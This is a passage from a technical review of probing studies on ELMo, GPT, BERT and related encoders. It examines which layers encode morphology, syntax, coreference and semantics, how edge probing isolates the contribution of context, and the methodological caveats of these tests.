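| Spelling control | 72.3 | 0.5 |
| Layer 0, 4-layer LSTM | 74.2 | 11.5 |
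| Layer 0, transformer | 87.1 | 48.8 |
| Layer 0, convolutional | 83.6 | 26.3 |

The control did almost as well as GloVe on the syntactic analogies, so spelling is enough to solve most of them. Because all three biLMs scored well below GloVe on the semantic ones, Peters and colleagues concluded that layer 0 faithfully encodes only morphology, "with little semantics". Elsewhere in the paper they make the stronger claim that the layer focuses "exclusively" on morphology.

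This is roughly right for the LSTM but not for the transformer. The spelling of "Oslo" doesn't indicate Norway, and the control's 0.5% confirms that letters alone are nearly useless for semantic analogies. The transformer's layer 0 solved almost half of them, so it must have learned a lot about what particular words mean. A network can learn this from letters because a spelling usually identifies a word, and training can then associate any information with it.

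Kim and colleagues had already seen this in a similar letter-based encoder trained on about a million words. After the letter filters, the words nearest to "you" were "your", "young", "four" and "youth", which merely look similar. The vectors then passed through "highway" layers, which copy some of the information unchanged and recombine the rest. After these layers, the nearest word to "you" was "we", and "though" was among the nearest to "while". The neighbours of "his" still included the misspelling "hhs".

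The highway layers may also explain part of the gap between the LSTM and the transformer. To save training time, Peters and colleagues gave the 4-layer LSTM a smaller letter encoder, whose highway layers work on 512 numbers per word instead of the 2,048 in the other networks. The matrices in these layers grow with the square of that length, so the whole encoder has about 2 million parameters in the 4-layer LSTM and about 18 million in the others. The LSTM, which scored only 11.5%, therefore has much less capacity in the layers that captured more than spelling in Kim and colleagues' model. But the encoder's size can't be the only factor, because the transformer and the convolutional network have the same letter encoder and still differ by more than 22 points. The layers above presumably also affect what layer 0 learns, since all the layers are trained together.

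The large differences in the analogy test did not appear when Liu and colleagues later trained linear classifiers to predict semantic tags from layer 0 of the original ELMo, the 4-layer LSTM and the transformer. Accuracy was between 83.8% and 84.0% for all three, compared with 80.9% for GloVe. But a classifier can score about 82% by memorising each word's most common tag, so the result may only mean that layer 0 identifies words well. The analogy test is more demanding because it works only if pairs such as Athens and Greece, and Oslo and Norway, differ in about the same direction.

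### Parts of speech

The researchers ran three tests on the contextual layers of the 4-layer LSTM, the transformer and the convolutional network. The table gives accuracy for parts of speech and pronouns and F1 for constituents, with each network's best layer in bold. For the convolutional network, it shows only six of the sixteen layers, including the best ones.

| Network and layer | POS | Constituents | Pronouns |
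|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1 | **97.36** | **80.8** | 46.5 |
| LSTM, 2 | 97.16 | 76.8 | 46.0 |
| LSTM, 3 | 96.90 | 75.8 | 48.8 |
| LSTM, 4 | 96.58 | 76.5 | **52.0** |
| Transformer, 1 | 97.30 | 75.8 | 47.8 |
| Transformer, 2 | **97.35** | 77.3 | 52.9 |
| Transformer, 3 | 97.25 | 78.5 | 55.7 |
| Transformer, 4 | 97.15 | **79.2** | **56.7** |
| Transformer, 5 | 96.90 | 77.7 | 54.7 |
| Transformer, 6 | 96.82 | 76.1 | 51.5 |
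| Convolutional, 1 | 97.09 | 67.4 | 41.5 |
| Convolutional, 3 | **97.19** | 73.3 | 44.2 |
| Convolutional, 6 | 97.09 | 77.4 | 48.5 |
| Convolutional, 9 | 97.00 | **78.6** | 51.7 |
| Convolutional, 12 | 96.97 | 77.4 | **52.4** |
| Convolutional, 16 | 96.43 | 75.7 | 51.6 |
| GloVe | 88.61 | 18.1 | – |
| Best simple rule | – | – | 47 |

The POS test was the same as for ELMo. In all three networks, accuracy is highest in a low layer and falls slowly towards the top. The exact position of the peak means little, because the transformer's second layer beats its first by only 0.05 points, or one word in two thousand, and layers 2 to 4 of the convolutional network differ by even less. The decline from the best layer to the top one is clearer. The top layer makes about 30% more errors than the best one in the LSTM, 27% more in the convolutional network and 20% more in the transformer.

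In layer 1 of the convolutional network, each word's vector depends on no more than three words on either side. The layer still tags 97.09% of words with the correct part of speech, within 0.3 points of the best score in the table. Part-of-speech tagging therefore requires very little context, so one would expect accuracy to peak near the bottom of a network.

### Constituents

A phrase covers several words, so a probe for phrases needs one vector for the whole run. Peters and colleagues got the idea for such a vector by plotting the cosine similarity of every pair of words in one sentence. In the lowest layer of the 4-layer LSTM, words from the same phrase, such as "the new international space station", had similar vectors, and the vectors changed abruptly at the phrase's edges. This suggested that the two words at the ends of a phrase might be enough to represent it. For a run from word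 $a$ to word $b$, the vector at layer $i$ is:

$$\mathbf{s}_{(a,b),i}=[\,\mathbf{h}_{a,i};\ \mathbf{h}_{b,i};\ \mathbf{h}_{a,i}\odot\mathbf{h}_{b,i};\ \mathbf{h}_{a,i}-\mathbf{h}_{b,i}\,]$$

The semicolons concatenate four vectors: the first word's vector, the last word's vector, their elementwise product, and their difference. The product and difference let a linear classifier use some relations between the two words that it could not compute from their separate vectors.

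The test covers every run of consecutive words in a sentence, and a 20-word sentence has 210 of them. For each run, a linear classifier predicts a type of phrase, or none, independently of its other predictions. The predicted phrases can therefore partly overlap, which phrases in a tree can't do. A final step selects a set of phrases that forms a valid tree, and the researchers compare this tree with the annotators' tree.

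The best layers reach an F1 of about 79 to 81, while GloVe reaches only 18.1 with the same procedure. With GloVe, the classifier has only the identity of the first and last words, and it proposes far too many phrases, only 11% of which are correct. A full parser built on the biLM vectors does much better than the linear classifier, at 93 to 94, but it has trained LSTM layers of its own. The linear test suggests that much of the phrase structure is already in the biLM's vectors.

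The networks begin to differ on phrases. The LSTM is best at layer 1 and loses four points at layer 2. The transformer improves gradually up to layer 4. The convolutional network starts far lower, at 67.4, and gains more than eleven points by layer 9. Its layer-1 vectors, which were almost sufficient for part of speech, are clearly insufficient here, presumably because many phrases extend beyond the words each vector covers.

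### Pronouns

Peters and colleagues tested coreference by comparing contextual vectors, without training a classifier. They reasoned that a pronoun and the noun it refers to should have similar vectors, because one can often replace the other. They collected 904 sentences that contained "he", "him", "she", "her", "it", "them" or "they", together with the expression the pronoun refers to. The test is to find the main noun of that expression. Pronouns suit this test because a word like "it" means very little by itself, so any similarity to the right noun has to come from context.

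Take the invented sentence "The company told the bank that it would pay", where "it" refers to the company. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the vectors of all the words at the layer under test.
2. Find the smallest phrase of more than one word that contains the pronoun, here "it would pay", and average its vectors.
3. Subtract this average from the pronoun's vector.
4. Among the earlier nouns that match the pronoun in number, here "company" and "bank", choose the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

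In symbols, if $p$ is the pronoun, $C$ is the phrase around it, and $n$ ranges over the candidate nouns, the chosen noun is:

$$\hat{n}=\arg\max_{n}\ \cos\Big(\mathbf{h}_p-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathbf{h}_i,\ \mathbf{h}_n\Big)$$

The subtraction is necessary because words in the same phrase have similar vectors, as the plot showed. Without it, that similarity would hide the weaker similarity to a distant noun.

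Peters and colleagues call this method unsupervised, and it learns nothing from coreference labels. But it still relies on linguistic knowledge, since somebody has to supply the phrases, the nouns and their number. Two simple rules use some of the same knowledge. Choosing the nearest earlier noun is right in 27% of cases, and choosing the first noun in the sentence is right in 35%. Requiring the noun to match the pronoun in number raises these figures to 41% and 47%. The best of the trained coreference systems at the time found the right noun in 64% of cases.

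Each network scores highest in its upper layers, with best scores ranging from 52.0% to 56.7%. Peters and colleagues describe this as well above the baseline, a rule that scores 47%. That description fits the transformer, which beats the rule by nearly ten points, but the LSTM and the convolutional network beat it by only about five. Layers 1 and 2 of the LSTM and the first five layers of the convolutional network do worse than the rule. The sample is also small. With 904 sentences, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the convolutional network's exact peak at layer 12 is not reliable. Its accuracy drops from 51.7% at layer 9 to 47.8% at layer 10, then recovers to 52.1% at layer 11, which looks like noise.

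The networks' advantage grows when the method ignores number and considers all earlier nouns, because the simple rules then lose 12 to 14 points and the networks lose only 2 or 3. Their vectors must already make a plural pronoun more similar to plural nouns than to singular ones. This is impressive for networks trained only to predict neighbouring words, but agreement in number is a matter of grammar. Sorodoc and Gulordava (2020) later studied an LSTM and a transformer in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*. They concluded that language models learn grammatical constraints on pronouns better than they learn what the pronouns refer to, although they found some traces of reference too.

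The pronoun test may also favour particular layers because it relies on the distance between vectors. In the plot of the single sentence, the top layer of the LSTM gave all the verbs similar vectors and placed "it" close to "government", the noun it referred to. Yet the top layer is the worst of the four for a POS classifier. The information that most affects the similarity between vectors can evidently differ from the information a classifier can extract from them. Liu and colleagues tested coreference with a trained classifier on the same LSTM and transformer and got a conflicting result, with lower scores in the upper layers.

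### The same order at different depths

In all three networks, the best layer for constituents is at or above the best layer for part of speech and at or below the best layer for pronouns. Only the convolutional network has a different best layer for each, with layer 3 for part of speech, layer 9 for constituents and layer 12 for pronouns. In the LSTM, layer 1 is best for both part of speech and constituents, and in the transformer, layer 4 is best for both constituents and pronouns.

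Even with these ties, the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the best layer for each test were chosen at random, this order would appear, ties included, in 31% of four-layer networks, 26% of six-layer networks and 20% of sixteen-layer networks. It would appear in all three about one time in sixty. So the order seems to hold beyond LSTMs.

Limited reach doesn't fully explain why the networks handle pronouns better in higher layers. The LSTM and the transformer also improve higher up, although both can use distant words from layer 1 onwards. In the convolutional network, the forward vectors at layer 7 already depend on 22 words, more than an average sentence in the training corpus, yet pronoun accuracy rises from 47.4% at that layer to about 52% in later layers. Some of this late gain may still come from reach, since a word at the far edge of the window has only one path through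 the layers and may have little influence.

The networks do differ in the relative depth of their peaks. Constituent scores peak a quarter of the way up the LSTM, just over halfway up the convolutional network and two-thirds of the way up the transformer. Pronoun scores peak at the top of the LSTM, but in the transformer they peak at layer 4 of 6 and then fall by five points. A statement such as "syntax is in the lower layers" therefore fits the LSTM much better than the transformer. The transformer also has the flattest curve for constituents, with scores varying by only 3.4 points across its layers, compared with 5 for the LSTM and more than 11 for the convolutional network.

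Information is spread more evenly over the transformer's layers, so a mixture of layers should help the transformer most, and for constituents it does. A scalar mix raises the transformer's F1 from 79.2 at its best layer to 82.8, the highest of all. The LSTM gains only 0.1 points, and the convolutional network gains nothing.

The application systems also learned how much weight to give each layer in their scalar mixes. In parsing, the largest weights fell at or near the layers that did best in the linear constituent test. For recognising names and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the systems that used the transformer relied heavily on layers 0 and 1. Both tasks depend a good deal on meaning, so if lower layers simply captured syntax and higher layers captured meaning, one would expect larger weights higher up. The transformer's layer 0 also solved nearly half of the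 semantic analogies, which may be why it was so useful. The top layer never received the largest weight. Peters and colleagues suggest that the top layers specialise in predicting words. Liu and colleagues later found that the most transferable layer is the first in LSTMs but usually near the middle in transformers.

### What varied besides the type of network

For the layer tests, Peters and colleagues trained one network of each kind, and the three differ in much more than how they process context. The LSTM has four times as many parameters in its contextual layers as the transformer, the convolutional network has four times as many layers as the LSTM, and perplexity ranges from 37.5 to 44.5. The shared order is more convincing because it appeared despite these differences, but they also make it hard to say why the networks' results differ.

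The transformer's lead on pronouns is the easiest difference to interpret. It can't be due to size or better word prediction, because the transformer is the smallest of the three and has a higher perplexity than the LSTM. It fits the argument about short paths between distant words. Sorodoc and Gulordava also found that their transformer outperformed their LSTM in every analysis. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) compared the vectors directly and found that models of the same family resemble each other more than they resemble other models, but that the training objective also has a strong effect.

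Relative depth is harder to interpret because the networks differed in both type and number of layers. The LSTM's pronoun accuracy was still rising at layer 4, its last. In a deeper LSTM, accuracy might have peaked before the last layer, as it did in the transformer.

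## What does context add to what the word alone tells?

Comparing layers does not show how much of a probe's score comes from the sentence rather than the word alone. On POS tagging, ELMo's best layer reached 97.3%, but GloVe vectors, which carry no context, reached 88.6%. To measure what context adds, Tenney and colleagues put eight kinds of labelling task into one format, which they call edge probing, and compared each encoder's contextual vectors with its context-free word vectors.

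ELMo's contextual vectors were a scalar mix of all three layers, so the scores show how much context contributes to ELMo as a whole, but not which layers that contribution comes from. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) later applied the same tasks layer by layer to BERT, a newer encoder.

### How edge probing works

Edge probing gets its name from treating the structure of a sentence as a graph. An edge is a label on one span (a run of consecutive words) or on a pair of spans. Parse trees, semantic roles and coreference all break down into such edges, and the probe predicts each edge separately.

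The paper's example is "I eat strawberry ice cream". The researcher marks the predicate "eat" and its argument "strawberry ice cream", and the probe has to predict the role of the argument. The correct label is A1, which here means the thing eaten. The procedure has five steps:

1. The frozen encoder reads the whole sentence and computes a vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ for each word.
2. The probe keeps only the vectors inside the two spans, so it never receives the one for "I".
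3. A linear layer reduces each remaining vector to 256 numbers, $\mathbf{p}_i=\mathbf{A}\mathbf{e}_i+\mathbf{b}$. Each span has its own $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, because the probe may need different information from a predicate than from an argument.
4. The probe pools each span into a single vector.
5. A small neural network takes the two pooled vectors, joined end to end, and outputs a separate probability for each possible role.

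The pooled vector $\mathbf{r}$ of a span $s$ is a weighted average:

$$\mathbf{r}=\sum_{i\in s}a_i\mathbf{p}_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p}_i)}{\sum_{j\in s}\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p}_j)}$$

The probe learns $\mathbf{w}$, so it can give "cream" more weight than "strawberry" if that helps. Both sums run only over words inside the span, so any information the probe gets about the rest of the sentence must come from the vectors themselves.

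John is pushed in "Mary pushed John" and does the pushing in "John pushed Mary". If a probe receives only the vectors for "pushed" and "John", and those vectors carry no context, its input is identical for both sentences and it must give the same answer. A probe that identifies John's role correctly in both must therefore be using context encoded in the vectors.

Five of the eight tasks have come up already: POS, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The other three are:

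- **Entities:** deciding whether a name such as "Disney" refers to a person, a place, an organisation or something else.
- **Relations:** classifying how two things are connected, for example as cause and effect.
- **Proto-roles:** listing properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it was aware of what happened or changed its state.

Coreference has two datasets. The second consists of Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that grammar alone can't solve. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", "they" could grammatically refer to either the characters or the audiences. Proto-roles also have two datasets, drawn from different texts.

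Researchers still use the format. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) builds on it to study analogies in large language models. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) uses all eight tasks and counts the first three as syntactic and the rest as semantic.

### ELMo with and without context

ELMo's lexical baseline is its own layer 0. The table gives the F1 that the probe reached with layer 0 alone and with the mix of all layers. The last column is the gain as a share of what the baseline got wrong:

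$$\text{share of errors removed}=\frac{F_{\text{ELMo}}-F_{\text{layer 0}}}{100-F_{\text{layer 0}}}$$

| Task | Layer 0 | ELMo | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% |
| Entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 44% |
| Semantic roles, core | 73.6 | 92.6 | 19.0 | 72% |
| Semantic roles, non-core | 75.4 | 84.1 | 8.8 | 36% |
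| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 24% |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Winograd pronouns | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | none |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% |

Because of rounding, some gains differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±3 points for Winograd, ±1 for proto-roles and at most ±0.5 for the other tasks.

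The two ways of measuring the gain rank the tasks differently, most of all for POS, which is seventh of the eleven rows in points but third in share of errors removed. Its gain in points is small because the word alone already gives the right tag in about nine cases out of ten. Context can help only with the rest, and ELMo uses it to remove two-thirds of those errors.

The baseline also depends on the dataset. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found that many test items also occur in the training data. By their count, a probe could label 45% of the constituents and 32% of the semantic roles just by memorizing training labels. For relations the figure is only 3%, which may help explain why layer 0 does so badly on that task.

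Subtracting a baseline can also understate what context adds. Suppose a vector encoded that "back" is a verb in this sentence but no longer encoded which word it was. Vectors like this might score worse than the plain word on POS as a whole, and the subtraction would then suggest that context had contributed less than nothing. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe the baseline vector $\mathbf{b}$ in both conditions:

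$$\text{contribution of }\mathbf{h}=\text{score}([\mathbf{b};\mathbf{h}])-\text{score}([\mathbf{b};\mathbf{0}])$$

The contextual vector $\mathbf{h}$ now has to supply only the information that the word lacks. Including layer 0 in the scalar mix partly protects Tenney and colleagues' ELMo scores from this problem, but scores for single layers have no such protection. Hewitt and colleagues measured the contributions of ELMo's two upper layers in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely labels. For POS, simple subtraction gives 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. About half of layer 2's disadvantage therefore came from losing information about the word itself. For dependency labels, layer 1 keeps a clearer lead, with 1.00 bits against 0.87. These results still support the earlier finding that layer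 1 is better for syntax, but the POS test had exaggerated its advantage.

### Does context help more with syntax than with meaning?

Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual encoders improve on their baselines mainly in syntax and much less in meaning. ELMo's results largely support this. It removes the largest shares of its baseline's errors on core roles, dependencies and part-of-speech tagging, and the smallest on proto-roles and Winograd pronouns.

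Core and non-core semantic roles provide the closest comparison, because they come from the same sentences and have similar baselines. Core roles, such as the doer and the thing affected, usually correspond to the subject and object of the verb. Non-core roles, such as purpose and cause, depend more on meaning. Context adds 19.0 points for core roles and 8.8 for non-core ones. The core roles in this dataset follow the PropBank annotation scheme, which *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) describes as closer to syntax than other schemes for semantic roles. But the probe had 411,000 training examples for six core labels and 170,000 for 21 non-core labels, so non-core roles may be harder to learn for reasons unrelated to meaning.

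Relation classification doesn't fit the pattern, because it is supposed to require semantic reasoning yet shows the largest gain in points. The researchers suspected that single words elsewhere in the sentence were enough to identify the relation. In one test sentence, a burst "has been caused by" water pressure, and "caused" alone suggests a cause-effect relation. To test this, they gave the baseline probe a bag of words, which records the words of the sentence without their order, and this produced more than 70% of the gain from ELMo. So for most relations, the vectors need only contain some information about which other words are present. The same addition produced 20 to 50% of the gain for entities, depending on the encoder, and much less for the other tasks.

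The weak results are harder to interpret because they come from small datasets, where a probe may fail to find information that is present. The probe had about two million training examples for POS but only 7,600 and 4,900 for the two proto-role datasets, and 1,800 for Winograd. Relations showed a large gain with only 6,900 examples, so a small dataset doesn't rule one out, at least where simple cues are available. Kuznetsov and Gurevych later reported extracting proto-role properties from multilingual BERT, contrary to earlier reports.

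True and false pairs are equally common in the Winograd puzzles, so ELMo's score of 53.5 is little better than guessing. Networks that learn from word prediction can do much better. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had passed 90% accuracy by 2019. Those systems were transformers whose developers had continued training the whole network on similar puzzles, which edge probing rules out by design.

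### An untrained ELMo and a view of nearby words

Even an LSTM with random weights mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, so a gain over layer 0 doesn't prove that ELMo learned anything useful about context. Tenney and colleagues therefore built a version of ELMo with the trained layer 0 but random weights everywhere above it. They used orthonormal matrices, which essentially rotate a vector without stretching it, so that information doesn't fade too quickly as it passes through the network.

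This random network did clearly better than layer 0, but overall the learned weights accounted for more than 70% of ELMo's gain. The split varies a lot between tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reran the experiment with slightly different scoring, and its layer 1 accuracies put the random network's share of the gain at about two-thirds for POS and one-sixth for constituents.

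The second control tested how far the useful context extends. The probe again used layer-0 vectors, but a convolutional layer let it combine each word with its neighbours. Averaged over the tasks, the probe closed 72% of the gap between layer 0 and full ELMo with one word on either side, and 79% with two.

These figures show that a high edge-probing score is weak evidence that an encoder represents the structure of whole sentences. They are consistent with the result from the random network, since most of what ELMo learned may well concern nearby words. That learning is still not trivial, because the convolutional layer learned which neighbours matter from the task's labels, while ELMo was trained without labels.

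For constituents, the probe that had access to two words on either side matched ELMo. This may be partly because the probe pools each span with a weighted average, which ignores word order. With layer 0, the probe can detect which words are in "is a global brand" but not that "is" comes first, which strongly suggests a verb phrase. A convolutional layer restores some of the order, and so does ELMo, so part of ELMo's 15.4-point gain might make up for this weakness in the probe.

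Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, tested six pooling methods on later encoders and found that the pooling method mattered more than the encoder, as long as the encoders stayed frozen. Methods based on the first and last words of a span did best on constituents, where a plain average scored more than ten points below the best method. For coreference, methods that use the whole span did better. No pooling method suits all eight tasks equally well, which is another reason not to read too much into differences between the tasks.

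On dependencies, part-of-speech tagging and core roles, the local probe with two words on either side reached 80 to 90% of ELMo's performance. It fell further behind on coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles. Tenney and colleagues infer that ELMo's smaller improvements on these more semantic tasks come largely from distant words.

"What do you learn from context?" tested how distance affects dependency labeling by sorting word pairs by how far apart they are. The local probes and the random network did best on adjacent words and got worse quickly as the distance grew. Full ELMo lost only 7 points of F1 between adjacent words and words with eight others between them. This is the clearest sign in the study that training taught ELMo to carry information across a sentence.

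### What one word's vector reveals about the others

Another way to isolate context is to choose a task on which the word alone is useless. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained a classifier on the vector of one word to predict a property of another. For example, the classifier predicted from the vector of "questioned" whether the subject was singular or plural. They chose the words so that GloVe vectors gave only chance accuracy, so any accuracy above chance can be attributed to context without subtracting a lexical baseline.

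ELMo's layer 2 passed the test for most properties. The classifier could tell from every word in the sentence whether the subject was singular or plural and whether it was animate, although less well from the object noun. When the researchers lengthened the sentences with relative clauses and adjectives, the classifier recovered the subject's number much less well from the object noun. ELMo therefore loses some information over distance, which fits its lower scores on distant dependencies.

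Information about the exact subject noun faded faster across the sentence than information about general properties such as number. The classifier had to choose the right noun from 30 candidates, and its accuracy with ELMo fell sharply on the determiners and the object noun.

Close to a word, however, ELMo does keep a fairly exact record of its neighbours. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained a probe to name the word next to a given one, from a vocabulary of 8,282:

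| ELMo vectors | Previous word | Next word | Two words away | Three words away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 11.3% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Layer 1 | 43.9% | 43.7% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Layer 2 | 34.9% | 33.7% | 15.9% | 10.1% |

This is a problem for edge probing, where hiding the other words from the probe was meant to ensure that the encoder had already worked out their relation to the span. If the vector of "John" also reveals that the previous word was "pushed", the probe might work out the relation itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that neither the lexical baseline nor the random network can rule this out, because the baseline has no information about neighbours and the random network may record them less well than the trained encoder does.

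Their explanation is most plausible for tasks that depend on adjacent words, where the convolutional probe also did well. It is less convincing for dependencies that span eight other words, because the probe could identify a word even three places away only about one time in eight. But a probe could still use partial information about distant words, so the distance result doesn't refute their explanation.

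### CoVe, GPT and BERT

Tenney and colleagues ran the same tasks on CoVe, the translation encoder, and on two transformers. GPT, from OpenAI, has 12 layers and predicts the next word, so each word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it. BERT, from Google, learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides at once, and has versions with 12 and 24 layers. In the table, the first number is the encoder's lexical baseline and the second is its score with context. The transformer scores use a scalar mix, like ELMo's, while CoVe's use its top layer joined to GloVe vectors.

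| Task | CoVe | GPT | BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 85.7 → 94.0 | 88.2 → 95.0 | 88.4 → 96.7 | 88.1 → 96.9 |
| Constituents | 56.1 → 81.6 | 65.1 → 84.6 | 68.4 → 86.7 | 69.0 → 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 75.0 → 83.6 | 77.7 → 94.1 | 80.1 → 95.1 | 80.2 → 95.4 |
| Entities | 88.4 → 90.3 | 88.6 → 92.5 | 90.9 → 96.2 | 91.8 → 96.5 |
| Roles, core | 56.2 → 81.0 | 65.1 → 92.0 | 74.9 → 93.6 | 76.3 → 94.6 |
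| Roles, non-core | 67.7 → 78.8 | 73.9 → 84.1 | 76.4 → 85.9 | 76.9 → 86.9 |
| Coreference | 72.9 → 79.2 | 71.8 → 86.3 | 74.9 → 90.2 | 75.7 → 91.4 |
| Proto-roles, first | 73.7 → 77.1 | 79.2 → 83.1 | 79.2 → 86.1 | 79.6 → 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, second | 76.6 → 80.2 | 82.2 → 83.5 | 81.7 → 83.8 | 81.6 → 84.1 |
| Winograd | 52.1 → 54.3 | 51.7 → 53.8 | 54.3 → 54.9 | 53.0 → 61.4 |
| Relations | 51.0 → 60.6 | 58.2 → 81.0 | 57.4 → 82.0 | 56.2 → 82.4 |
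| Average | 69.1 → 78.1 | 73.0 → 84.4 | 75.1 → 86.3 | 75.2 → 87.3 |

Context raises ELMo's average from 75.4 at layer 0 to 84.4, which is 6.3 points above CoVe. ELMo's layer 0 is already 6.3 points above GloVe, CoVe's baseline, so context adds almost the same number of points to both. ELMo's higher scores could therefore come largely from its better word vectors, which have access to spelling and so to endings such as "-ing". Context does remove a larger share of ELMo's errors, 37% against 29% for CoVe, because ELMo has fewer errors to begin with.

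On coreference, context helps the transformers more than ELMo. It adds 14.5 points for GPT and 15.7 for the larger BERT, compared with 8.7 for ELMo. This agrees with the earlier pronoun test, in which a transformer biLM did better than an LSTM. It also limits the conclusion that context helps more with syntax than with meaning. For the larger BERT, context removes about 65% of the baseline's errors on coreference and 58% on constituents, so the more semantic task benefits at least as much.

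The larger BERT was also the only encoder to make visible progress on Winograd, but its score of 61.4 has a confidence interval of about ±6. Some runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the network type, because the encoders also differ in size, training task and data. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, about four times as much text as ELMo. The researchers tested one of these factors by training a copy of GPT on ELMo's news corpus. It scored only 0.15 points higher on average than the original, which was trained on books, so the kind of text seems to matter little for GPT.

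### What the marked spans give away

In every edge-probing task, the researcher tells the probe which spans to label, which removes much of the work that a parser or a coreference system has to do. GloVe reached an F1 of only 18.1 in Peters and colleagues' constituent test, where the classifier had to find the phrases itself, but it reaches 56.1 in edge probing, where the phrases are already marked. The two tests use different classifiers and texts, but the large gap suggests that finding a phrase depends on context far more than naming its type does. Edge probing may therefore understate what context contributes to syntax.

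Toshniwal and colleagues added tasks in which the probe predicts whether a span is a constituent, or whether it refers to anything. The pooling methods that worked best for detecting referring expressions were mostly not those that worked best for linking them in coreference. The two steps seem to use different information in the vectors, and the original coreference task tests only the linking.

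All the datasets are in English, where word order largely shows who did what to whom. In a language that marks this with case endings, the word alone would reveal more and context might add less. Probing results can also depend on the annotation scheme, as Kuznetsov and Gurevych found when they used multilingual BERT to compare three schemes for semantic roles on the same English and German sentences.

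## Are the upper layers more semantic or only more specialised?

Two small tests had suggested that ELMo's first LSTM layer is better at syntax and its second at meaning. In 2019 Liu and colleagues compared the layers on a much wider set of tasks and argued instead that the upper layers of an LSTM are more specialised in predicting words. In their view, some semantic information appears there because it happens to help with prediction.

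### Seventeen tasks on every layer

The study covers six frozen encoders: the original ELMo, the 4-layer LSTM and 6-layer transformer that Peters and colleagues had trained on the same news text, GPT, and the two sizes of BERT. Liu and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each combination of layer and task. The classifier receives the word's vector for tasks about a single word, or both vectors and their elementwise product, $[\mathbf{h}_1;\mathbf{h}_2;\mathbf{h}_1\odot\mathbf{h}_2]$, for tasks about a pair.

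Many of the tasks come from earlier studies, including POS tags, CCG supertags, semantic tags, names and the constituents above a word. One of the new tasks is identifying the meaning of prepositions, a specialised kind of word sense disambiguation. Each preposition has one label for what the word itself contributes (its function) and another for the relation it expresses in the sentence (its role). In a sentence about visiting a business after reading its reviews, "after" is labelled for time and explanation.

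Event factuality is about whether something happened. "Jo didn't remember to leave" implies that Jo stayed, while "Jo didn't remember leaving" implies that Jo left. The classifier rates each event on a scale from −3 to 3, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and human ratings, multiplied by 100. Semantic dependencies link words that are related in meaning. In one test the classifier decides whether two words are linked, and in another it labels a known link. Other tests involve finding grammatical errors in learners' English and identifying the parts of a sentence that a word like "and" joins.

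The preprint counts seventeen tasks. Some of them have two datasets or two sets of labels, so each layer has 21 scores.

### Semantic labels in ELMo

These are some of the scores for the original ELMo, with GloVe for comparison:

| Task | GloVe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCG supertags | 71.58 | 73.43 | **93.31** | 91.23 |
| Great-grandparent constituent | 41.21 | 41.57 | **67.50** | 62.32 |
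| Dependency labels | 77.54 | 82.05 | **96.13** | 94.72 |
| Semantic tags | 80.92 | 83.99 | **93.82** | 92.41 |
| Semantic dependency labels | 71.84 | 77.48 | **93.31** | 90.22 |
| Event factuality | 49.70 | 52.49 | **73.20** | 72.11 |
| Preposition function | 51.54 | 52.41 | **84.87** | 83.11 |
| Preposition role | 40.79 | 41.45 | 74.12 | **75.44** |
| Names | 53.22 | 64.39 | **82.85** | 82.80 |

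Layer 1 beats layer 2 on 20 of the 21 scores, including most of the semantic ones. Layer 2 makes 23% more errors than layer 1 on semantic tags and 46% more on semantic dependency labels, compared with 30% more on POS tags and 36% more on ordinary dependency labels. This is evidence against the idea that layer 2 represents syntax less well because it represents meaning better, since its semantic scores should then at least match layer 1's.

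Semantic tags and semantic dependencies both overlap with syntax, so they are not the cleanest tests of meaning. Factuality and prepositions are probably better, and on these layer 2 comes closer to layer 1, though it scores higher only on preposition roles. The scores are consistent with a test set of 456 prepositions, so its lead of 1.3 points there would be six prepositions. Layer 1 leads by eight prepositions on preposition functions, and neither gap means much with a sample this small.

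Layer 2 led by 1.6 points in the 2018 word sense test, which seems to contradict these results, but the two kinds of test depend on word identity to different degrees. The word sense method compares an occurrence of "play" only with the stored senses of "play", so it works just as well if a layer no longer records clearly which word it represents. A semantic tag classifier has to sort all the words in the language at once, and the word alone gives it the right tag more than 80% of the time, so its score falls if layer 2 records word identity less clearly.

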